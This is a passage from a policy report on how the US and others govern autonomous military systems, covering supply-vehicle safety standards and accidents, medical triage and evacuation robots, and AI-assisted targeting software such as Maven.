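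The consequences of the collision were mostly commercial and administrative. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy's drone-boat office came under review after a series of setbacks. Its admiral had already lost the job over a complaint unrelated to the collision. A year later, the Department of the Navy (2026) put robotic systems under a single manager to correct years of fragmented buying that had "dispersed accountability".

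Little public information is available even about accidents as well known as these. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the accidents to software glitches and omits the human error that Reuters' source described. Neither account explains which command reached the towed boat or why the boat responded to it, which an engineer would need to know to prevent another accident.

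### Accidents in the air and on the road

The Marines published details of a June 2013 crash in Afghanistan, in which an unmanned K-MAX helicopter went down while delivering supplies to Camp Leatherneck. No one was hurt. Investigators ruled out mechanical failure. The flight plan assumed a headwind, but the helicopter met a tailwind and began to sway. The operators' attempt to steady it set its 900-kilogram load swinging, and the helicopter crashed. The investigators concluded that earlier intervention or a newer weather report could have prevented the crash. Having operators ready to step in did not help much, because the problem was hard to correct by the time it was obvious.

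Public accounts of accidents with driverless military trucks are scarcer, so the most useful cases involving ground vehicles are civilian. In April 2022 a truck operated by the American company TuSimple swerved left on an Arizona motorway and hit a concrete barrier. According to the company's internal report, the people in the cab had re-engaged the self-driving system without restarting it properly, and the system carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, but a better design would have discarded the old command regardless of how the people in the cab restarted the system.

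The real death most similar to the supply truck's hypothetical accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each change erased its record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict her path. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

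### The safety standard for military equipment

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the supply truck because it is unarmed, but the truck still has to meet safety rules. The main one is the Department of Defense's military standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), whose current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The standard covers hardware and software from design to disposal, whether or not the system is a weapon. Some reformers want consequence-based rules like this one for AI.

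DeLuca and Vega (2024), who work on engineering policy at the Pentagon, explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that the Pentagon's engineering instruction requires a programme's lead engineer to apply the standard's method. They say the 2023 change added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. The 2012 text already required engineers to consider hazards to the public, so the standard covered the villager at the roadside before the change.

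Engineers list each hazard and grade the severity of the worst accident it could plausibly cause. "Catastrophic" includes any death, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" covers injuries that cause at least a day of missed work, and "negligible" covers the rest. Financial loss also counts, so the destruction of a $10 million machine is rated catastrophic even if nobody is hurt.

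They then estimate how likely the accident is, on a scale from "frequent" through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two grades. A fatal accident is a high risk if it is occasional or more likely, a serious risk if it is remote, and a medium risk, never a low one, if it is improbable. Engineers can avoid these ratings only by removing the hazard, and under the standard, training and warning signs do not count as removal.

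### Working through the truck's obstacle detection

Suppose the hazard is that system A fails to detect a person on the road. This could cause a death, so the severity is catastrophic.

Suppose also, with invented figures, that this failure kills one person for every 10 million kilometres driven. A truck that covers 20,000 kilometres a year for 15 years has about a 3% chance of killing someone. That fits the standard's description of "remote" for a single item, which is unlikely but possible. The army owns 500 of these trucks, so together they will kill about 15 people. The standard classes an accident that "will occur several times" in a fleet as "occasional". The risk is therefore serious if the engineers assess one truck and high if they assess the fleet. Programmes must write down the numerical definitions they use, and a reviewer should check that choice first.

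Any such estimate for software is shaky. The standard acknowledges that engineers cannot work out how often a software function will fail from historical data, as they can for a brake pipe. It therefore adds a second method, which combines severity with the amount of control the software has. The more control it has, the more analysis and testing the programme must do:

| Control category | A version of the truck that fits | Work required if an error could kill |
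|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software steers and brakes, and nothing else can intervene safely in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | A separate brake can stop the truck in time | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person must confirm each movement, with independent backups for each known hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
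| 4. Influential | Software suggests a route to a human driver | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Software records fuel use | None |

Whether software is "autonomous" here depends on whether anything can catch its mistakes, not on who selects the target, as in Directive 3000.09. A truck with no targets may therefore still be in the strictest category.

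Whether the truck belongs in category 1 or category 2 depends partly on its stopping distance. At 40 kilometres an hour, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second, the truck needs about 15 metres to stop once the brakes are applied. If a separate radar-operated brake takes half a second to react, the total is 21 metres. A remote supervisor might need 2.5 seconds to see the video, react and send a command, which would make the total 43 metres. If dust hides a pedestrian until the truck is 30 metres away, the radar brake can stop the truck in time but the supervisor can't, so a programme could not honestly use that supervisor to justify moving the truck out of category 1.

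Adding the radar brake does not reduce the required analysis, as the table shows, but it should make the accident less likely. The standard ranks such measures by effectiveness. The best is to design the hazard out, for instance by using the truck only on closed roads. Next come changes that reduce the danger, such as a lower speed, then engineered devices like the brake, then alarms, and finally signs and training. Programmes should avoid relying on signs and training alone for a hazard that could kill, which is sensible for the truck because nobody will have trained the villagers.

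A programme can skip the analysis, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must either pay for the work or ask a more senior official to accept the high risk.

### Where the standard is weak on AI

Code analysis is of limited use for software that learns from examples. An engineer could inspect every line of the program that runs a neural network, find no errors, and still learn very little about whether the network can recognise a crouching child. That ability depends on millions of numbers that the network acquired in training.

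The Pentagon knows about this gap. At a 2023 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, a speaker noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A technical group later found 62 gaps of various kinds in it, according to 2024 NDIA slides, which also discuss a possible new edition, 882F. In the meantime, programme managers can use a separate safety guide, an updated version of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The update, announced in the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, assesses the state of AI and autonomy, but it offers precepts to help managers, which are weaker than a required test.

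Civilian standards could fill part of the gap. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) observes that the military standard gives little detail on which precautions suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's standard for electronic systems. That standard mainly deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. A camera system that works as designed but misses a man in camouflage has not malfunctioned. The car industry wrote a separate standard for that problem, ISO 21448, which is probably more useful for system A.

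### Rules for flying, sailing and driving

Unlike a supply truck, a cargo drone needs an airworthiness assessment, which Pentagon policy requires for military aircraft with or without a pilot on board. Airworthiness authorities in each service, separate from the office that wants to buy the aircraft, decide whether it is fit to fly. The assessment can be lighter for small drones that operate away from people.

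The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to boats, including naval ones. They require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The drafters had sailors in mind, and lawyers still argue about whether cameras and microphones are enough. The regulations are clearer that a vessel under power must keep out of the way of one that can no longer manoeuvre. On the facts Reuters reported, the boat that struck a stalled one failed to do that.

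On American roads, the truck is subject to fewer rules than a civilian truck, because federal motor vehicle safety standards exempt vehicles built to military specifications and sold directly to the armed forces.

### What the truck's reviewers do not have to check

The safety standard is detailed enough that a programme following it carefully may learn more about the truck's dangers than three busy senior officials would. The main weakness is who approves the result. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the programme manager normally accepts medium and low risks, a more senior executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. The troops who will use the system must also formally agree to serious and high risks.

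If the manager's own engineers rate a fatal accident as "improbable", the manager can accept the risk without approval from anyone outside the programme, but if they rate it as "remote", a superior and the users must agree. The people who make the estimate have the most to gain from a lower one, and there is little data on software to check it against. Senior review of weapons reduces this problem by including policy officials and the Joint Staff, who are not responsible for getting the system built on time.

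The standard also has no equivalent of the directive's tests against an adaptive enemy. It deals with "mishaps", which it defines as unintentional harm, and its method suits faults and errors better than deliberate deception. Engineers have to take the operating environment into account, so they may consider false lane markings, but they don't have to test for them. Cybersecurity rules, which cover break-ins to the truck's computer, don't cover someone who fools its cameras from the roadside.

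Operational testing could make up for this, because testers outside the programme can play the enemy. But Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, and it now monitors only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported in Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

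The services investigate accidents, and programme offices have to help with the most serious cases by analysing the hazards involved. Much of what safety investigators learn stays confidential so that witnesses will speak freely. This justifies protecting testimony, but not withholding the basic facts. The safety board published an almost second-by-second account of the Tempe crash, while outsiders know the cause of the Navy's collision only from an anonymous source. Senior review would not solve this, since the department does not publish the results of such reviews.

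### When a supply vehicle becomes a weapon

Armed forces have often put weapons on machines they bought for other purposes. The Predator drone was an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft until the US Air Force fitted it with Hellfire missiles in 2001. In 2016, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In Ukraine, heavy drones can deliver water on one flight and drop bombs on the next, and manufacturers sell tracked supply robots that can also carry a gun turret.

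The clearest example among supply vessels is the *Ranger*, a commercial ship that served offshore platforms before the Pentagon converted it to sail with little or no crew. In September 2021 it launched an SM-6 missile from a container on its deck, which required very little change to its navigation. In August 2025, according to Dawn, the Navy invited proposals for medium and large drone vessels that could carry containers, surveillance equipment or strike weapons, so the same ship might change roles in port when a crane swaps its load.

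Directive 3000.09 applies once a platform is no longer unarmed, but it does not define "unarmed". Missiles in a ship's hold are cargo, like the shells in system A, but missiles in a working launcher make the ship an armed platform. A vessel designed to take a launcher may sail for months without one, and it is unclear whether its designers must follow the directive during that time. The safer reading is that they must if the programme plans to arm the vessel, because the directive sets requirements for design as well as use.

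Small robots raise the same question. A photograph in Breaking Defense (2026) shows troops at an army exercise demonstrating a ground robot built to carry infantry equipment, with quadcopters mounted on it. The robot is still a carrier if the quadcopters carry only cameras, but if they carry warheads and launch from it, it looks more like a means of delivery, which the Pentagon includes in its definition of a weapon system.

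A supply vehicle that is armed later may also need senior review, depending, as for any weapon, on whether a person or the software picks the targets. In either case, the driving software will already exist, and its developers may never have tested it against an enemy trying to outwit it. They would then have to run those tests when changes are expensive and troops may already depend on the vehicle. Programme managers who expect their vehicle to be armed one day would do well to run the tests from the start.

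### The new drone offices

In 2026 the Pentagon began to manage unmanned systems as a single group, whether or not they carry weapons. On 29 June Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The portfolio almost certainly includes unmanned supply trucks, because the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager control of "unmanned ground systems" without qualification, along with surface vessels, small aircraft and autonomy software. The document does at one point describe the portfolio as "offensive and defensive systems", which might suggest weapons only.

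The largest acquisition programmes and the Navy's current medium drone ship are exceptions and stay with the services. The manager controls aircraft only in the three smallest size groups, up to about 600 kilograms, so the portfolio includes the TRV-150 but not a helicopter the size of the K-MAX. The list also includes "logistical support to unmanned systems", but that means supplying drones with fuel and spare parts, not using drones to supply troops.

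The manager sets safety certification standards for every programme in the portfolio, oversees operational testing, decides whether programmes may advance and can halt the fielding of any system, but has no authority over how commanders use the machines. A manager concerned about obstacle detection could require every driverless truck to pass the same test against false road markings, and no rule about weapons would prevent this.

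The same person is also responsible for speed. The memo tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount", and the Pentagon's announcement, in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), presents the post as a way to field drones quickly and in large numbers. One official will therefore set the safety standards and answer for delays in meeting them. An executive board that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research will advise the manager. These three officials take part in senior review of weapons, but the memo does not give them approval over individual systems. The board excludes the under secretary for policy unless the deputy secretary adds that post.

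The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could be broader still. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a command with "service-like authorities" to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate had already proposed a combatant command for robotics (Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*). Each service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army also plans a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) traces that plan to a memo of 1 October.

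The joint command has no authority yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin work. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities" that deliver "persistent combat power". The first phrase includes supply trucks, but the second suggests that they won't be the priority. Officials are due to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not pass the necessary law. Those powers might include deciding who accepts the risk that a driverless truck will kill someone.

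## Medical triage, treatment and evacuation

System B, the casualty-ranking software, applies no force, so it is not a weapon. But unlike a supply truck, which kills someone only when something goes wrong, it can contribute to a death while working as its designers intended. If two wounded soldiers need the only surgeon, the one it ranks second may die waiting.

Machines can also control treatment and carry the wounded away:

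| Task | Inputs | What the machine decides | What people do | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking casualties | Vital signs, images, injury reports | Who needs help first | Follow or overrule the list | Overlooked casualties, hidden bleeding |
| Controlling treatment | Blood pressure, blood oxygen | How much fluid, drug or oxygen to give | Approve each change, or supervise | False readings, renewed bleeding |
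| Evacuation | Maps, video, position | Route and speed, if it drives itself | Usually steer from a distance | Lost link, crash, no care on the way |

### Matching an algorithm to a medic

Software that ranks casualties is difficult to test because experienced medics disagree about hard cases. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its In the Moment programme, the programme's manager noted that the usual ways of evaluating AI need people to agree on the right answer first (DARPA, 2022). The programme instead measured how closely an algorithm's choices resembled those of a person whom others trust.

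Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one contractor did this. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses some tendency, such as favouring one's own unit, and simple arithmetic is then used to select the option whose rating is closest to the chosen person's score. For example, if a medic scores 0.2 on that tendency, and the model rates treating a comrade first at 0.9 and treating a stranger first at 0.1, the algorithm selects treating the stranger first.

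In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four tendencies: favouring one's own unit, weighing patients' moral responsibility for the situation, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Participants then rated algorithms that resembled them to different degrees.

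Participants trusted algorithms more when the algorithms were similar to them, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose which algorithm to hand decisions to, they preferred the matched one to an unadjusted baseline 85% of the time. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, although Kitware's work in that phase has moved to cybersecurity.

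Neither result shows that a matched algorithm saves more patients. A medic who favours comrades may well trust software that does the same, but the law of war forbids that preference in the order of treatment. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing such settings, includes a case in which the unadjusted model treats a thief first because the thief has the more serious injuries. Moral desert is one of the tool's adjustable attributes, and turning it up could reverse the order, so in this case a model matched more closely to a person might make the worse triage decision.

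### Finding the wounded

DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year competition, dealt with the earlier step of finding casualties and judging how badly hurt they are. In the final, in November 2026, drones and ground robots searched a mock open-air market simulating the aftermath of a tornado. Some of the 54 simulated casualties were in collapsed buildings and cellars, while others were in cars or wandering about asking for help. The University of Maryland team RoboScout won $1.5 million with custom drones and three four-legged Spot robots, according to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*.

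DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) barred team members from helping the triage software, even by confirming a category it had proposed. In the human-machine rounds, medics used the software's results to find and treat people, and robots were not allowed to touch casualties. Half the score in those rounds depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties. Only 20% depended on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated before they "died", so the team that saved the most simulated lives would not necessarily have scored highest. In a separate test of injury assessment, a system could qualify for a prize by getting 60% of evacuation priorities right.

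In the 2025 round, performance depended heavily on the setting. The round had two courses, a crashed C-130 aircraft and a night ambush. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page lists the winning team, DART, with 536 points on one course and 192 on the other. Another team, UAS-DTU, scored 109 on the course where DART scored 536, and 278 on the other. An army that chose its software after a trial on only one course could easily have chosen software that performed worse on the other.

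The 2025 scoring also penalised missed haemorrhages and false alarms equally, although a missed haemorrhage can kill and a false alarm mostly wastes a medic's time. A correct report on severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two, so guessing by coin toss earned one point on average.

Triage robots can miss some of the people who most need help. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Gaus, a member of the winning team, says that robots can overlook people who are half-buried or missing a limb if the training data contained no such cases.

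Sensors worn on the body avoid the need to search for casualties. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes a system that turns soldiers' vital signs into a triage colour and an estimated chance of survival, to help a person make the final decision. But enemy soldiers and civilians do not wear the sensors, so a triage list based only on sensor data would leave them out.

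### Controlling treatment

Bleeding caused 90.9% of potentially preventable deaths among combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2001 to 2011, according to an analysis cited in *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*. Replacing lost blood takes constant adjustment, because too little fluid starves the organs of oxygen and too much can raise blood pressure enough to restart the bleeding.

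A closed-loop controller measures blood pressure, compares it with a target and changes the speed of a pump. One common design calculates the flow like this:

flow = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of error

The error is the target pressure minus the measured pressure, and engineers choose the three constants. With a target of 65 millimetres of mercury, a reading of 50 and a hypothetical Kp of 4, the first term is 60 millilitres a minute. The second term corrects persistent error, and the third slows the pump as the pressure approaches the target.

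The formula responds to low pressure in the same way whatever the cause. If a wound is still open, more fluid may increase the bleeding and lower the pressure again, which makes the controller pump faster. If a blocked pressure line reads too low, the controller can also give a large amount of fluid to a patient who needs none. Ventilators that adjust oxygen automatically can also act on wrong readings. The usual finger sensors tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin, so the ventilator may give them too little oxygen.

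*Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* distinguishes between controllers that advise, those that keep a clinician in the loop and those that act alone. A medic can check each suggestion when treating one patient but probably not when treating ten, which is when automation is most useful.

Most of the military evidence comes from animals and test benches. *Automated closed-loop resuscitation of multiple hemorrhages* (Marques, Ford and colleagues, 2017) used repeatedly bled sheep to compare a controller that followed a fixed decision table with one that used fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees such as "slightly low". *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers* (Snider, Berard and colleagues, 2022) compared four types of controller and reported that researchers still had no consensus on design. The work has since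 spread to drugs that raise blood pressure when fluid alone doesn't. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations on a bench.

In May 2026, DARPA began seeking robots that could drag casualties to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs, as Peck (2026) reported in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*. DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone.

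### Evacuation by robot in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience of evacuating the wounded by robot than these American projects. Its ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. That count combines supply, evacuation and combat missions, so it does not show how many of the wounded arrived alive. Much of the demand comes from a shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, which Mukhina (2026) puts at 80% in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*.

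In one case that autumn, a drone delivered more than a litre of blood to a wounded soldier, who needed it before a ground robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground (Vivdych, 2026, *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*). At 5 kilometres an hour, such a journey takes nearly three hours, with no medic on board to help if the passenger stops breathing.

*Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that people still steer most of these machines, as they do most supply robots. That is starting to change. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres in late November with nobody steering, on a route that troops had first scanned with a laser. This freed the crew to watch for mines and drones, but any new shell crater makes the scanned map out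 of date.

Ukraine is also testing an evacuation aircraft, StarGate, near the front. It can lift 150 kilograms and fly 15 kilometres one way, even under jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests First Aerial Drone Designed to Evacuate Wounded Soldiers*. It should be much faster than a ground robot, but a breakdown in flight is far more likely to kill the passenger.

Russian drones and artillery attack the ground robots, and one evacuation required four of them (Murdoch, 2026, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*). Whether such attacks are lawful depends partly on how the robots are used.

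### When the law protects a medical robot

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects vehicles that carry the wounded or medical equipment. Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines medical transports as those "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and under the control of a competent authority. This treaty binds Ukraine and Russia but not the United States.

Many robots both haul military cargo and evacuate the wounded. *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Ukrainian brigade evacuated wounded civilians with a robot that usually hauls ammunition. The protocol allows temporary assignment, so a robot can qualify for protection while it does only medical work, but a drone pilot watching from above may be unable to tell when that work has begun. A red cross would help, but leaving it on while the robot delivers shells would be a misuse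 of the emblem. A wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is not a lawful target, even if the robot carrying them has no protection.

Protection also depends on who runs the transport. Chatham House (2026) explains that the special protection for medical services covers only services that belong to a party to the conflict, or that a party has authorised and still controls. A volunteer group's evacuation drone might therefore have only the general protection of civilian objects.

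A medical transport loses its protection if its users commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian duties, but normally only after they have ignored a warning. An uncrewed robot has no one aboard to receive a warning, and its operator may be several kilometres away. The most likely harmful act is probably sharing information. If a triage drone's camera also shows commanders where enemy troops are, the enemy can reasonably treat it as a reconnaissance drone.

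The protocol has a stricter rule for aircraft. A medical aircraft may not search for the wounded over contested or enemy-held ground without the enemy's prior agreement. The drafters were thinking of crewed helicopters, but the rule is a problem for drones like RoboScout's, whose main job is to search.

### Medical-device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat patients, including software. Makers of the riskiest devices usually need clinical evidence before they can sell them, while makers of many moderate-risk devices need only show that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers faulty sensors, safe fallback modes and clinicians who stop paying attention. An automated blood pump would have to go through this system.

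The casualty list is harder to classify. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the reasons for its advice and do not have to rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or patterns from sensors, so a list based on continuous heart readings probably counts as a device, while one based only on injury reports that medics type in might not. Classification also depends heavily on stated intent, as it does for non-lethal weapons, so a developer could call the product an evacuation planner and say that it is for transport, not treatment.

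The armed forces have a faster route to new medical products. Since 2017 the FDA has been able to authorise unapproved products, including devices, for a wider range of military emergencies involving life-threatening risks to American forces. It must find that a product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA used this power in 2018 to authorise freeze-dried plasma for the military. The lower standard is reasonable when a soldier would otherwise bleed to death, but troops may use a product before anyone has firm evidence that it works.

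Clinicians provide a further check. Military doctors need licences, and medics work under protocols that doctors approve. The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace, so a commander's order does not by itself justify neglecting a patient. The check weakens if medics have no time to question the list.

### Five casualties and three places

The First Geneva Convention, which binds the United States, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. This rules out putting comrades before enemies, but it does not specify how a programmer should weigh a small chance of saving one person against a large chance of saving another. *Emergency War Surgery*, the American military's surgical handbook, lists both preserving life and returning as many troops as possible to combat among the goals of combat medicine.

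Suppose that an evacuation robot has room for three of five wounded soldiers and will return for the others in six hours. Ukraine's National Guard has just received a robot that can carry three, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger*. The numbers below are invented:

| Injury | Survival: first trip / second trip | Gain in survival | Return to duty: first trip / second trip | Gain in return to duty |
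|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal bleeding | 80% / 20% | 60 points | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| Head wound | 30% / 10% | 20 points | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| Leg wound | 95% / 80% | 15 points | 20% / 10% | 10 points |
| Broken forearm | 100% / 98% | 2 points | 60% / 20% | 40 points |
| Hand wound | 100% / 100% | 0 | 70% / 20% | 50 points |

The robot saves the most lives by taking the soldiers with the abdominal, head and leg wounds. On average, 4.03 of the five then survive and 0.6 return to duty. Taking those with the hand, forearm and leg wounds returns the most soldiers to duty, an average of 1.5, but only 3.25 survive. Over 100 such incidents, the second policy returns 90 more soldiers to duty, but 78 more die.

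A developer could also combine the aims by giving one return to duty half the weight of one life. The abdominal wound still ranks first (0.60), but the hand wound (0.25) and forearm wound (0.22) now rank above the leg and head wounds (0.20 each). This setting alone changes two of the three passengers, and a medic who sees only the final list would not know why.

Defenders of the military aim can argue that if a position falls for lack of soldiers, the wounded waiting there may die too. But using that aim to decide the order of treatment conflicts with the Geneva text, because a shortage of riflemen is not an urgent medical reason. The convention mentions treatment and not seats on a robot, but this is a weak defence when the seat determines whether treatment comes in time. Treating minor wounds near the front would often serve both the military and medical aims, since it takes no evacuation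 places from the dying.

### Who has to approve the choice

No US rule appears to require a named person to approve the weights in such software. The Geneva rule limits the choice of weights, and a legal adviser who knew about the setting should object to the half-weight version, but nothing guarantees that anyone will consult one. The FDA would examine whether the software does what its maker intends, which could force the maker to state an aim, but it would not decide how a commander and a surgeon should balance survival against military need. The rescinded framework under National Security Memorandum-25 had a category for health decisions about personnel, but it did not approve any particular ranking.

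Officials already approve similar choices about medical care. The defence secretary sets the policy on how long patients may stay in a theatre of war before evacuation, and commanders approve rules on which civilians and allies may be treated in military hospitals. A senior medical officer could approve a triage weighting in much the same way.

Only some autonomous medical systems are therefore lightly governed. For pumps and ventilators, the FDA can demand clinical evidence as a reviewer outside the Pentagon, which the supply truck lacks. The casualty list has weaker protection because its classification is uncertain and a reviewer might never examine its aim. Evacuation robots fall mainly under the same safety standard as the truck, since a medical device regulator has little role in assessing driving.

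These reviewers could each assess one system without anyone assessing how the systems work together. Suppose a robot carries a wounded soldier connected to an automated pump, which gives 5 millilitres of blood a minute from a 500-millilitre bag. The bag lasts 100 minutes, which is enough for a planned 90-minute journey. If jamming extends the journey to three hours, the pump will run dry with nobody on board to change the bag, even if the pump and the robot each passed their own review.

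## Software that helps choose targets

System E, the target-ranking software, can cause deaths only if a commander accepts its advice and a weapon carries out the strike. Its status under a weapon-based rule is unclear because it applies no force itself. But software of this kind can give commanders hundreds of possible targets in a day, and one wrong entry can lead to a strike on a school.

### From sensor feed to strike

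The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms on drone footage to recognise people and vehicles, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. Targeting software generally works in five steps, though systems differ in how many they automate:

1. The software matches drone video, radar, satellite images and written reports by place and time, so that a radio signal and a lorry at the same spot appear as one object.
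2. An image-recognition model marks objects that resemble its training examples and scores how sure it is of each.
3. The software ranks the results by the commander's priorities, for example putting missile launchers above trucks.
4. It estimates civilian harm from the weapon's blast area, the type of building and the number of people likely to be there at that hour.
5. It matches the target with an available weapon and sends the proposal to a person, who approves it, rejects it or asks for more information.

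Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes in a single program, Maven, by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

An early error can also make later steps look more reliable than they are. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate of civilian harm in the fourth step will count soldiers instead of pupils, and the low result will make the strike easier to approve. The rescinded framework under National Security Memorandum-25 restricted the use of AI for such estimates.

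When targets are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, 10 of the 5,000 vehicles in a district are missile launchers. A model that finds 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers will flag 9 launchers and about 50 harmless vehicles. It classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, but only 15% of its alerts are correct. If reviewers wrongly approve a fifth of the false alerts, they will authorise strikes on 10 harmless vehicles, more than the 9 launchers the model found.

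Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* reports that Maven recognised tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, according to Air Force Times, so they are a poor guide to today's models.

### The same software inside and outside a weapon

The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system lists functions such as cueing and prioritising targets, but it covers software that performs them only if the software is part of a weapon system.

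Engineers could install the same image-recognition model in a tank's sight and on a server at headquarters. In the sight, it highlights enemy vehicles for the gunner, and the directive's testing rules apply because the model is part of the tank. On the server, it highlights the same vehicles for an officer, who radios their position to the tank. A mistake by the model could kill the same people in either case, but a lawyer can argue that the server is a separate tool. That argument is weaker if the server sends coordinates directly to the tank's gun, but the directive does not specify how close the connection must be for the server to count as part of the tank.

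The details of the list are a bigger problem. It includes prioritising "selected" targets, but system E ranks possible targets before anyone has selected them. It omits estimating civilian harm and choosing a weapon. Because the list is not exhaustive, an official could reasonably include these functions or leave them out.

The directive treats selection as the decision to engage a target. On a literal reading, an officer who quickly clicks to accept a hundred recommendations has selected a hundred targets. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" weighs against such brief review, but it sets no minimum review time or standard of evidence.

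### What officials have confirmed about Maven

American officials openly say that they use AI in targeting. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg promised Maven stable funding in a memo making it a permanent programme, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command already used it. Hegseth told senators that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Lee, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said AI tools were cutting work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

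The most specific official figure comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the document was authentic. According to Just Security, Stanley made the declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven.

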